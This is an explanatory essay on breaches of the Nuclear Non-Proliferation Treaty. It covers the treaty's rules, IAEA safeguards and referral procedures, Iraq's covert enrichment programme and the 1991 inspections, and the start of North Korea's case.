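# Defections from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran

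## The treaty's rules, its inspectors and its exit clause

Most of the world's governments have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Governments began signing it on 1 July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970 with 43 members. Some forecasters at the time expected 25 to 30 states to have nuclear weapons within twenty years, but today only nine have them or almost certainly have them.

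Four members have nonetheless seriously violated the treaty. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes, which Iraq lost and Libya gave up. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran is still a member, though its nuclear sites have been attacked in two wars since June 2025 and its parliament has prepared bills to withdraw. Which rules each state broke, and how others could respond, depends on a few pages of law and some basic physics.

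### The bargain

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The five states that qualify are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it may have built since. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons or by persuading the members to amend the treaty. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including each of the five.

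The treaty's central promise is in Article II, where the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive nuclear weapons, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. In Article III they agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check that they are keeping nuclear material out of weapons. These checks are called safeguards.

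The non-nuclear-weapon states get two things in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members able to help others with equipment and know-how undertake to do so. In Article VI all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament.

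This bargain is more precise about safeguards than about disarmament. Under Article III, a state must open talks on a safeguards agreement by the day it joins the treaty, and the agreement must be in force within eighteen months. Article VI sets no deadline beyond "an early date" and provides for no inspectors. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that members must not only hold disarmament negotiations but conclude them, though it named no year. Many non-nuclear-weapon states consider the five nuclear-weapon states in default, and some critics treat that default as an excuse for leaving the treaty.

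Article IV recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy only "in conformity with" the promises not to spread or acquire weapons. The treaty does not list permitted and forbidden technologies or limit how far members may enrich uranium. Governments and lawyers still argue about whether the right covers plants that can make bomb material as easily as reactor fuel.

The United Nations counts 191 members of the treaty, including North Korea, whose status is in dispute. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel neither confirms nor denies having them. These three can't usefully be called defectors, because they never agreed to the treaty's terms. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but on 11 May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

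### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear explosion needs a mass of material in which each atom that splits causes more than one other to split. In practice, the material has been either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope U-235.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% U-235, and nearly all the rest is U-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two isotopes are the same element, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them. Engineers instead use the difference in their masses, which is little more than one per cent. The usual method is to turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it at great speed in a tall, thin cylinder called a centrifuge. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in U-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them in groups, each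 feeding the next.

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. Typical power-reactor fuel, enriched to about 4% U-235, contains 24. The ratio falls to four at 20% enrichment, two-thirds at 60%, and one-ninth at 90%, the level that weapons usually need. Most of the unwanted U-238 has therefore been removed by the time uranium is fit for a power station. The remaining work falls less steeply than the number of unwanted atoms, but by the standard engineering measure, roughly three-fifths of the effort needed to produce a kilogram of 90% uranium is complete at 4%, and about nine-tenths at 20%. A state with a plant for reactor fuel has done most of the enrichment work for a bomb, and it can do the rest with the same kind of machine.

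Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors make it. When an atom of U-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 within days. A reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat, tiny compared with a commercial power station, makes very roughly eight kilograms in a year of steady running. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, technicians can separate them chemically by dissolving the used fuel in acid and extracting the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. Used fuel is lethally radioactive, so they must do this by remote control behind thick shielding.

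The IAEA's measure of a bomb's worth of material is the "significant quantity", which is 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. An enrichment plant that leaves 0.3% U-235 in its waste would need about six tonnes of natural uranium to produce one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, warned that Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% could yield as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press report in Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*. That stock holds about 265 kilograms of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

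Making the fissile material is the hard part of building a first bomb. The principle of the simplest uranium weapon, in which a charge fires one piece of uranium into another, has been public for decades, and the United States dropped such a weapon on Hiroshima without testing the design first. A plutonium bomb is harder to build because it needs a precisely timed inward explosion, and a warhead small enough for a missile is also harder. Enrichment and reprocessing require industrial plants, years of work and specialised parts that few countries make. Inspectors can also weigh the material these processes handle, and the whole safeguards system depends on this.

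### What the inspectors check

Before the treaty, a state typically accepted IAEA checks only on specified facilities or materials, often items that a foreign supplier had sold it on that condition. Article III called for wider safeguards, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member governments, approved a template for the new agreements. The template is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. A state that signs on these terms accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, anywhere under its control.

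The method is bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear industry into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and reports the figures. Inspectors take their own measurements and compare. For each area and period they work out a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, because every measurement has an error, and inspectors must state the margin along with the result. The margin is trivial at a small research centre, but at a plant handling a tonne of plutonium a year, an error of one per cent is ten kilograms, more than a significant quantity. Cameras and seals supplement the accounts by showing whether anyone has moved material between visits. The stated aim is the "timely detection" of a diversion of significant quantities, and deterrence through the risk of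 being caught early. The template gives inspectors no power to physically stop a diversion.

The governments that negotiated the template wanted to protect their industries. It requires the Agency to request only the minimum information it needs, protect commercial secrets and avoid hampering the state's economic development. A state may object to a particular inspector, in which case the Agency proposes another, and only repeated refusals go to the Board. Safeguards do not apply to mines or ore mills. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, if it first makes an arrangement with the Agency.

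The largest weakness lay in practice more than in the text. For two decades inspectors mostly checked the material that states had declared, at the sites where they had declared it. In *IAEA safeguards* (2022), John Carlson, a fellow of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues that the law never confined them to this. He points out that the template covers all material "required to be safeguarded", including hidden material, and provides for special inspections beyond the routine ones. Any other reading would let a state escape its promise by not declaring material. Carlson is right about the wording, but inspectors can make little use of a right to look for hidden plants if they have no information about where to look. Iraq exploited this gap, and the discovery that it had done so led to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information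 and wider access so that they can also look for undeclared material and activities.

### From a report to a veto

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Agency's 1956 founding charter, sets out the procedure for a breach. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith". It also reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly, a step known as referral. The article uses "shall" for each step, so the process is automatic in theory, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*.

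A finding of non-compliance is far from automatic in practice, partly because the governments that decide have interests of their own, and partly because they have never agreed on what non-compliance is. Carlson takes it to mean a material breach, one that goes to the purpose of the agreement. The obvious case is diversion, the use of nuclear material for a weapon. The negotiators of the model safeguards agreement knew that inspectors were very unlikely to find a bomb, so they allowed the Board to refer a state when the Agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. Carlson argues that inability to verify is not enough by itself, and that the Board should find diversion more likely than not. A flat refusal to cooperate, however, is sufficient ground for a finding because it defeats the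 agreement by itself.

By 2022 the Board had reported six states for non-compliance: Iraq in 1991, Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993, Libya in 2004, Iran in 2006 and Syria in 2011. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008 had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board judged those breaches very serious but made no finding of non-compliance. Carlson attributes them to poor training, weak regulators and a poor safeguards culture. The distinction is defensible, because a hidden enrichment plant is harder to explain innocently than a badly supervised laboratory. But an accused state can still complain that friends of powerful countries are treated leniently, and Carlson himself worries that inconsistency will destroy the system's credibility.

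Iran's second referral shows every stage of the process. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites, but took fifteen months to refer it. The Board must refer such cases but has no deadline for doing so. It adopted the referral on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. A referral needs only a simple majority of those present and voting, and abstentions do not count, so 14 votes would have been enough. The resolution asked Grossi to forward it to the UN in New York with two earlier resolutions and his latest report, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). China, Russia and Iran had already denied that the vote had any legal basis.

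The Board can do little more by itself. It can cut off Agency assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and it can recommend that the IAEA's full membership suspend the state's rights, which takes a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can impose penalties that bind every country. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. These are the same five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and any of them can block penalties against an ally.

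Two votes in the autumn of 2026 show that Russia and China can stop the Security Council from punishing Iran but not from discussing it. On 17 September the Council voted on an American draft to extend the work of a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, two voted against and two abstained (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The draft failed because the two against were Russia and China. On 27 October the Council voted on whether to hold a meeting about the Board's referral of Iran. The count was the same, with Russia and China again opposed, according to *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026) in Kayhan, a hardline Iranian newspaper. The motion passed because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that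 works on conflicts, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. Twenty years earlier, when relations among the five permanent members were different, the same rules had led to sanctions.

### The way out

Article X allows a member to withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must notify all other members and the Security Council three months in advance and state what those events are.

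The exit clause lets a state leave "if it decides" that its reasons are grave enough. The events it cites must concern nuclear weapons in some way, so a trade quarrel would not qualify, but the departing state also judges whether they meet that test. No vote follows, and no court or committee is charged with ruling on the state's reasons. The three months' notice gives other governments time to bargain or threaten, and the Security Council can still act against a threat to peace, subject to the veto. Since North Korea, the only state to try to leave, used the clause, lawyers have disputed how strictly a state must follow even these few steps.

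Leaving the treaty also ends the inspections, because a safeguards agreement based on the 1972 template lasts only as long as the state is a member. Older agreements on particular facilities, suspended during membership, may take effect again, and suppliers may have attached their own conditions to what they sold. But Article X does not require a state to return reactors, fuel or know-how it obtained as a member. A government could in principle build an enrichment plant under Article IV, stockpile uranium under inspection, give three months' notice and keep everything.

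That course would be lawful at each step, so it is important to distinguish three acts that are often lumped together as "cheating" or "defection". A safeguards breach is a failure to declare material or to let inspectors do their work, and the IAEA's Board judges whether one has occurred. A breach of Article II is an attempt to get the weapon itself, and no body is formally responsible for judging it. The IAEA's remit under the standard agreement is nuclear material, so a state that designs a warhead and tests its explosives without any uranium could be breaking the treaty's central promise even if all its nuclear material is accounted for. A state can also breach safeguards without seeking a bomb, as the Board in effect concluded about South Korea and Egypt. Withdrawal under Article X does not breach the treaty, even if the state's purpose is to build a bomb, but under the general law of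 treaties it does not excuse what the state did while it was a member.

Iran's position in late 2026 involves the treaty's rules, its inspectors and its exit clause. The Board has found a safeguards breach, and Iran denies ever having sought a weapon. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that on 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the Iranian parliament's national security commission, said withdrawal bills were ready and awaited only a decision by the state. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, replied that the government had made no such decision and that Iran keeps its obligations as long as it remains a member.

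## Iraq: a secret enrichment programme beside inspected sites

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and for two decades appeared to comply with it. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha outside Baghdad, and checked the fuel for its research reactors. Thorne (1992), an IAEA official who led one of the missions sent to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the buildings visited in these earlier inspections covered not much more than a quarter of the site.

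Elsewhere on the same site, Iraqi physicists were learning to enrich uranium. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) estimated that the resulting programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991. The figures are rough, since Kay first gave them to the US Senate after only five months of inspections. Both had served on the teams that uncovered the programme, and they called it the first known case of a member using the treaty as cover for an all-out attempt to build the bomb.

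### The strike on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor and a smaller one, together known as Osirak. That September Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor before it had started up.

Politicians have cited the raid ever since as proof that a small air strike can stop a nuclear programme. The usual claim is that without it Saddam would have had a bomb by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, where he first argues that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. The CIA thought it could make about 1 kilogram a year, Iraqi scientists 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. At those rates, Iraq would have needed one to eight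 years to collect a significant quantity.

Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium in front of French technicians, who worked at the reactor and filed daily reports. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, and would have used up fuel faster than research could explain. France, which supplied the fuel, could have cut it off.

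Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, replies that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because the loss of the reactor forced it to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was harder. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumes the reactor could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far more than other estimates allow.

Reiter also thinks the raid made Saddam more determined. He released Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and put him to work on the programme. It grew from 400 scientists to 7,000 and moved out of the inspectors' sight. In the accounts Reiter cites, Jafar also talked Saddam out of leaving the treaty: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

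Much of this evidence comes from Iraqi scientists' memoirs and interviews, and some of the witnesses may be unreliable. Khidhir Hamza, who has spoken the most, exaggerated his experiences, according to a former inspector who had once written an article with him. Iraq's government had its own reasons to blame Israel. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, when the government admitted in July 1991 to enriching uranium, it told the UN that secrecy had been necessary because international guarantees had failed to protect its facilities. Iraq was also at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, which would have been reason enough to spend more on weapons.

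Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on newer Iraqi sources, finds that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before but left Iraq with a slower and more difficult technical route. Reiter disagrees about the 1970s. He believes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. The two agree that Israel destroyed a reactor that foreigners were watching, and that within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb by a route they were not watching. This shared finding matters most for anyone planning another strike. Nobody can show that Iraq would have left enrichment alone if the reactor had survived, so the claim that the raid speeded up the programme is less secure than the claim that it failed to stop it.

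### Magnets, centrifuges and reactor fuel

From 1982, Iraqi scientists worked in parallel on several ways of enriching uranium. They looked at gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, but dropped it partly because they feared that the purchases it required would attract attention. Their main choice was electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned. In this method, a machine called a calutron fires a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the lighter U-235 atoms slightly more than the U-238 atoms, so the two land in different collectors.

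Calutrons are slow and consume enormous amounts of electricity, but Iraq had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power. The method also suited a secret programme because, as Davis and Kay point out, any research laboratory could buy the necessary materials, machine tools and electronics without an export licence. For the largest parts, the iron cores of the magnets, the Iraqis ordered rough castings from European foundries and did the final machining in Iraq, because it would have revealed the parts' purpose. They started from American data that had long been public, and modern electronics allowed them to design machines that would run more than half the time.

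A Yugoslav firm constructed the buildings of the first full-scale plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, to Iraqi specifications. Iraq then used the plans to build a duplicate at Ash Sharqat in the north. Tarmiya alone was to cost an estimated $2–3 billion. It had no air defences or rings of fencing, but the army had closed off the whole surrounding area. Western intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts overlooked the enrichment method because it had been out of use for more than forty years. During the war, American planners listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. They learned its importance when a diverted aircraft hit the main building with a few rockets and hundreds of Iraqis rushed to carry out the equipment.

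The centrifuge programme was much less secret. Western agencies had followed Iraq's purchases for years, and the European press wrote about them, according to Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Kelley, an American weapons scientist, became a deputy leader of the IAEA's team in Iraq. The designs resembled early machines from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and Iraq had bought controlled items such as special steel and carbon-fibre rotors from various Western suppliers. Inspectors later found enough magnet parts for the motors of 10,000 centrifuges. But by August 1990 Iraq had only one working centrifuge, though it was planning a plant of 1,000.

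Iraq's quickest way to build a bomb was to use material that the IAEA was already inspecting. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93% for the Osirak reactor in 1980, and Iraq also held highly enriched fuel for its Soviet reactor. In September 1990, a month after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to extract uranium from this fuel and enrich it further. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that the order came from Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and head of the weapons programmes, according to an IAEA report circulated by the UN Security Council (1995).

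According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the Iraqis planned to wait until inspectors had made their routine visit in November 1990, then divert all the fuel and turn its uranium into a weapon by April 1991. Inspectors came twice a year, so their next visit would have been around May, and the fuel accounts would have revealed the theft only after the bomb was due to be finished. The bombing that began in January 1991 interrupted the plan.

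### The inspections of 1991

Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted on 3 April 1991, made the end of the war conditional on Iraq's disarmament. Iraq had to declare all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles, and the means of making them. The Council told the IAEA to destroy, remove or render harmless whatever could contribute to a nuclear weapon, and gave the rest of the disarmament work to a new UN Special Commission. Iraq accepted on 6 April. On 18 April it declared that it had no weapons-usable nuclear material. On 27 April it admitted to some nuclear material and facilities but left out the whole enrichment programme.

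The first mission arrived in mid-May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. The inspectors quickly found the declared fuel, some of it in pits on farmland where the Iraqis had buried it during the heaviest bombing, and Iraqi staff helped to measure it. The undeclared buildings were more troubling because workers had stripped them of equipment, burned records, and wrecked some of them further after the air raids. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electrical supply far larger than that work required. Davis and Kay report a 175-megawatt substation, with 132 one-megawatt transformers feeding a single building. People who had worked on the Manhattan Project's calutrons studied the team's photographs, and at about the same time an Iraqi defector described a huge electromagnetic project on which he said he had worked as an engineer.

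By June the Iraqis were burying, digging up and moving large metal discs, and American reconnaissance was tracking them. On 23 June the second team asked to enter a military compound at Abu Ghraib, where it could see crates through the fence. The guards refused, and when they opened the gates three days later the place was empty. The inspectors therefore arrived at a camp at Fallujah on 28 June without warning. The guards again kept them out, but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Others drove some 30 kilometres around the camp to catch up with the convoy and photographed its cargo while Iraqi security men fired at them. The discs were the poles of calutron magnets. When asked to produce the trucks, Iraq assembled a different convoy, and the inspectors spent two days documenting that it carried none of the photographed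 equipment.

International pressure grew, and on 7 July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium by the electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical methods. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of Iraq's own phosphate fertiliser plants. An efficient enrichment plant would need about six tonnes for each significant quantity, so it could in principle have produced material for more than sixty bombs from that stock. On 18 July the IAEA Board condemned Iraq for breaching its safeguards agreement.

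Iraq still denied any work on a weapon. In September Kay led a team of 45, most of them Americans by Kelley's account, to look for the programme's paperwork in Baghdad. On 23 September they found it in an office building, along with design calculations for an implosion bomb. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back for about six hours and removed those of the weapon design group, but the inspectors had already got two key progress reports out. At a second building the next day they found personnel and purchasing records and refused to hand them over. Iraqi forces then held the team in the car park for four days, while television crews filmed and the inspectors read documents over the telephone to their headquarters. Both sides finally agreed that each could keep copies.

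The papers described work on explosive lenses, a firing system and the neutron source that starts the chain reaction. Iraq admitted in October that it had studied weapon design, and then that its materials centre at Al Atheer had served the weapons programme. Over the next few years the inspectors supervised the demolition of more than 50,000 square metres of buildings, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' compilation of the Agency's reports. The last weapons-usable uranium left Iraq in February 1994.

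### How close Iraq came

Davis and Kay's article opens with an estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. It does not show how they reached that estimate, but their figures allow a rough check. Tarmiya's main hall had room for 70 separators, of which eight were running and 17 were being assembled when the bombing began. If all 70 had worked as designed, they would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, which Davis and Kay count as enough for one or two bombs. At the same rate per separator, the first 25 would have taken about 17 to 34 months to make 15 kilograms.

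That estimate fits the published range, but it assumes that every machine would work as designed. The one machine whose performance Davis and Kay describe was delivering less than a third of its intended output. Nobody had tested the second-stage separator, which was meant for the final enrichment. Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium in total, at an average enrichment of 4%. The engineering was excellent, but Davis and Kay say they do not know whether Iraq could have made the full plant work. The estimate is better read as the earliest possible date than as the likely one.

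An estimate of 18 to 30 months, counted from January 1991, would have given Iraq enough material for a bomb between mid-1992 and mid-1993. Other estimates give later dates. According to Reiter, Jafar thought in 1990 that the centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994, with enough material for one bomb. David Albright, the former inspector who had written with Hamza, expected centrifuges and calutrons together to produce enough for two bombs by 1995. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* put a small arsenal in the mid-1990s. It put the bomb or two from the crash programme no earlier than 1991. Iraqi scientists had also not finished designing the explosive lenses or the neutron source, so Reiter doubts that they could have had a working weapon by 1991 by any route.

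### What the old rules could not find

Ordinary inspectors would have needed a reason to ask to see a transformer factory at Tarmiya, and the IAEA had none. It had never used its right to make special inspections, and Davis and Kay found no record of any member requesting one in Iraq or offering information to support it. The Agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

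Iraq also obtained a little plutonium despite the safeguards on declared material. It secretly made about 3 grams by putting nuclear material into a fuel bundle meant only for display and irradiating it in the inspected Soviet reactor. It separated another 3 grams from fuel elements that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Six grams is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so the accounting did protect against large diversions from declared stocks, but it did not cover the rest of the programme.

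The methods that worked in 1991 were satellite photographs, a defector, unannounced visits and the threat of more sanctions. They were available because Iraq had lost a war, and they still missed a good deal. Despite four years of the most intrusive inspections the IAEA had ever carried out, inspectors did not learn until August 1995 of the crash programme, a plan to divert fuel that IAEA staff had been counting. They learned of it when Kamel fled to Jordan and Iraq, expecting him to talk, released many of the documents it had withheld.

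### What the IAEA changed

The Board and its staff spent the next six years repairing the safeguards system. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could look for undeclared material as well as check declared material. The Agency began to accept information from governments' intelligence services and compare it with what it already knew, which made the inspectors dependent on a few governments. Kelley describes how the United States disguised secret information about Iraq, fed it to the inspectors and managed the early missions heavy-handedly, which annoyed the IAEA's team. Using intelligence also lets a state under inspection call the inspectors spies, and the information can be wrong.

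Inspectors gathered their own evidence through environmental sampling. Enrichment and reprocessing release microscopic particles that settle on walls, machines and clothing. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the dust, which can reveal enrichment even after the equipment has gone. In Iraq, some early samples were contaminated at the IAEA itself, and the false positives led to mistaken accusations. The IAEA then wrote strict rules against contamination. Kelley thinks the technique added little in Iraq, but one survey was useful. Samples from the country's waterways showed that Iraq was not running a secret plutonium programme.

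Some of what the Agency wanted went beyond existing agreements, so in May 1997 the Board approved the model for a new one, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material, its factories for centrifuges and other enrichment equipment, and its exports of specialised nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a declared nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there, and can visit other places on 24 hours' notice to check the state's reports. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country, though a state that can't grant access to the chosen place may offer a neighbouring one.

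These rules would have exposed much of what Iraq did. Inspectors could have visited the closed three-quarters of Tuwaitha at short notice, and Iraq would have had to report its centrifuge factory at Al Furat. The rules might not have exposed Tarmiya, because Iraq would have lied about it and inspectors would still have needed a tip before asking to take samples there.

The protocol's other weakness is that it is voluntary. A little over 140 states, most of the NPT's membership, now have one in force. Without one, the IAEA will not certify that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. Egypt and Brazil have none, and Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. The states that most worry their neighbours can therefore legally stay out, as Iraq could have done had the protocol existed in the 1980s.

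### The war over a programme that had ended

By the late 1990s the inspectors had a detailed and mostly complete picture of the old programme. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate counted 34 IAEA teams and 573 site inspections in six years, apart from routine monitoring, in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997). The UN Security Council (1997) circulated an IAEA report of more than 40 joint inspections since 1996 at sites capable of nuclear work, none of which had found any sign of banned activity. When the inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998, just before American and British air strikes, the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had never made a weapon and could no longer make weapons-usable material in any practical amount, according to findings reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

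In 1998 the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that finding no indication of banned nuclear work did not show that none existed. It thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and sample components, and noted that Iraq's scientists were still there. For the next four years, no inspectors were in the country to check whether the programme had been revived.

American officials assumed the worst about what they did not know. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, held that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts dissented. The evidence that became famous was Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges, and reports that it had sought uranium from Niger. The suspicion was understandable, since the same agencies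 had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and Iraq had lied to the inspectors until 1995.

The inspectors returned in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution, and the Iraqi government now cooperated with them. They raided Iraqi trading companies and copied their files, which, according to Kelley, contradicted Western claims of an active weapons programme. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, reported to the Council that three months of inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors had traced the tubes to a project to copy an artillery rocket, and the documents about Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to search the occupied country, concluded in 2004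 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

The IAEA was right, and its evidence was available before the war began. Its inspectors had twelve years of files on Iraq's scientists, suppliers and buildings, could go anywhere without notice, and were dealing with a government that feared invasion. Ordinary safeguards don't provide these conditions. The inspectors were also checking specific claims about tubes and contracts, so they could test each one. The IAEA has never claimed that it can prove a country the size of Iraq is hiding nothing.

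## North Korea: the only withdrawal from the treaty

North Korea was the first country where the IAEA used what it had learned in Iraq. Its inspectors arrived in May 1992, a year after the first mission to Tuwaitha. They had better laboratory methods and were newly willing to look at other governments' satellite pictures. By July they had evidence that the country's first declaration was wrong. In March 1993 the North Korean government gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect, then left the treaty in 2003.

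### A late start

Soviet engineers helped North Korea set up a nuclear research centre at Yongbyon, north of the capital, Pyongyang, and in 1979 the North Koreans began building there on their own. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), they started up a reactor with an electrical output of 5 megawatts in 1986. It runs on natural uranium, so it needs no enrichment plant. Its heat output is about 25 megawatts, enough to produce roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The North Koreans were also building two larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts, and a plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory to extract plutonium from used fuel.

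North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) says it joined grudgingly, because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of further nuclear help. Its safeguards agreement was due within eighteen months but took effect only on 10 April 1992, almost five years late. Until then, a 1977 agreement let inspectors visit only a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a test assembly. North Korea had refused to accept more inspections while the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea, and Washington withdrew them in 1991.

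For a few months relations were good. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Foreign Minister Kim Yong Nam had told a visiting American delegation that "the IAEA will be able to see anything it likes", including sites missing from the official list.

### Plutonium that did not match its waste

In its declaration of 4 May 1992, North Korea admitted that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams. It said it had done this once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from the 5-megawatt reactor. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the process.

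Such samples can reveal much about a plant's history. Plutonium-239 forms first in a reactor, and the longer the fuel stays in, the more of this plutonium turns into plutonium-240. The ratio between the two therefore shows how long the operators irradiated the fuel. A little plutonium stays in the waste after extraction, with the same ratio, so the product and waste from one batch should match. The samples also show when the extraction took place, because it removes americium, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays at a known rate.

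Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council in April 1993 that North Korea's plutonium and waste samples were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993). The mismatch meant that other plutonium and other waste had to exist. The analysis also pointed to several rounds of extraction instead of one, but it could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

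Kilograms of plutonium could have meant a bomb, whereas grams would have meant a laboratory experiment. American intelligence officials suspected that the operators had replaced much of the reactor's fuel during a long shutdown in 1989, which would have given them enough plutonium for one or two weapons. Ten years later, Du Preez and Potter wrote that this was widely believed but that there was no concrete public proof.

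The inspectors decided to look for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, while each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A significant quantity of eight kilograms would leave some 1,600 cubic metres, which needs a purpose-built store.

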